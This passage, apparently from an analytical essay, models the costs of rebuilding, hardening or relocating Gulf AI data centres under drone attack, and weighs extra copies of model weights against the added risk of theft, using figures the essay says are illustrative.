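| 0.5 | $250 million | $295 million | $725 million |
| 1 | $500 million | $470 million | $750 million |
| 2 | $1,000 million | $820 million | $800 million |
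| 4 | $2,000 million | $1,520 million | $900 million |

Moving has a high fixed cost, but its total cost hardly rises with the number of attacks. Hardening is best over a fairly narrow range of attack rates, between those that favour rebuilding and those that favour moving, and at two attacks a year it is nearly as good as moving. That range would be much wider if an underground building or better air defence stopped most attacks at an affordable price.

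All of these figures are invented, but $50 million per attack is plausible. Amazon's $150 million in credits comes to $50 million for each of the three sites damaged in early March, before any repairs. One $50 million attack a year would also cost 5% of the value of a $1 billion data centre, which is the rate Hoffman's broker was charging for insurance in April. At 8%, the top of the range reported in Hindustan Times, the yearly loss would be $80 million, and staying would cost $800 million against $780 million for moving. At wartime insurance prices, then, staying and moving would cost this owner about the same, though staying is probably slightly cheaper because premiums include the insurer's profit.

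Building underground can be judged the same way. An extra $12 billion on a $50 billion site is equivalent to $1.2 billion a year, or 2.4% of the site's value, so it pays if it prevents expected annual losses greater than that. Insurers charged at least twice that rate in April, but less than half of it in peacetime.

How long the attacks will last matters more than any other number here. The sums above assume that they never end. With two attacks a year, a 3% chance each year that they stop for good makes staying slightly cheaper than moving, at $769 million against $777 million. With a 20% chance, staying costs $333 million and moving $733 million, assuming that the company never moves back and keeps paying the higher running costs in its new location. Hindustan Times reports that the companies still building in the Gulf are betting on an end to the war, and on these numbers that bet can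 make sense even if the attacks have only a small chance of ending in any given year.

Whether to rebuild a destroyed site depends on how likely it is to be destroyed again. Suppose rebuilding costs $300 million and the new site would earn $80 million a year after running costs. In peacetime, at a 10% discount rate, that income is worth $800 million. If there is a 20% chance each year that drones destroy the site again, the owner should add that to the discount rate, which cuts the value to about $270 million, less than the cost of rebuilding. If the chance is 10%, the income is worth $400 million and rebuilding pays. Amazon has put off its next update on Bahrain until 2027 while it replaces equipment in the UAE. That would make sense if it thinks Bahrain is riskier, although the greater damage there may also explain the delay. Spare parts can make rebuilding quicker, but owners should store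 them away from the site they are meant to repair.

### Copying a model to safety

Moving a model is far easier than moving the chips that run it. A 2,000 GB file of weights takes under half an hour to send over a link of 10 gigabits a second. An owner that limits outgoing traffic to slow a thief can't send the file that fast, so it would have to place a copy abroad beforehand. Marks recommends contracts that let critical AI systems shift to allied countries within minutes, which in practice also requires a copy already there.

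An attacker has to destroy every copy of a model to eliminate it but needs only one copy to steal it, so each extra copy raises the risk of theft. Suppose each site holds a copy and has a 5% chance a year of destruction and a 2% chance of theft, independent of the others. Adding a second site cuts the chance of losing the model altogether from 5% to 0.25%, but raises the chance of theft from 2% to about 4%. With five sites, the chance of theft is nearly 10%. Spreading a campus across the UAE therefore protects the chips, but makes the weights easier to steal if every site runs the same model.

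Whether destruction or theft is the greater risk depends on how much each would cost. If retraining a destroyed model costs $200 million and a theft would do $2 billion of harm, a second running copy reduces the expected annual loss from destruction by $9.5 million but raises the expected annual loss from theft by about $39 million. An encrypted offline backup, with its key stored elsewhere, may have only a 0.2% chance of being stolen each year, so it would provide the same $9.5 million reduction while adding only about $4 million in expected theft losses.

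Customers can't use an offline backup, though, so a provider that wants to keep serving the Gulf from local data centres has to run its model there. It could run a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, and keep its best one at home. Limiting dangerous abilities to vetted users avoids the problem because it creates no new copy of the model. Guarding every site to SL5 would help against theft, but companies are already reluctant to pay for that at even one site.

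The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, the Emirati company behind the campus, so a provider there would be trusting a foreign state with the building as well as its air defences. If drones damage the building badly enough, the provider may be unable to get in and wipe the drives, so any weights on them should already be encrypted, with the keys held in another country.
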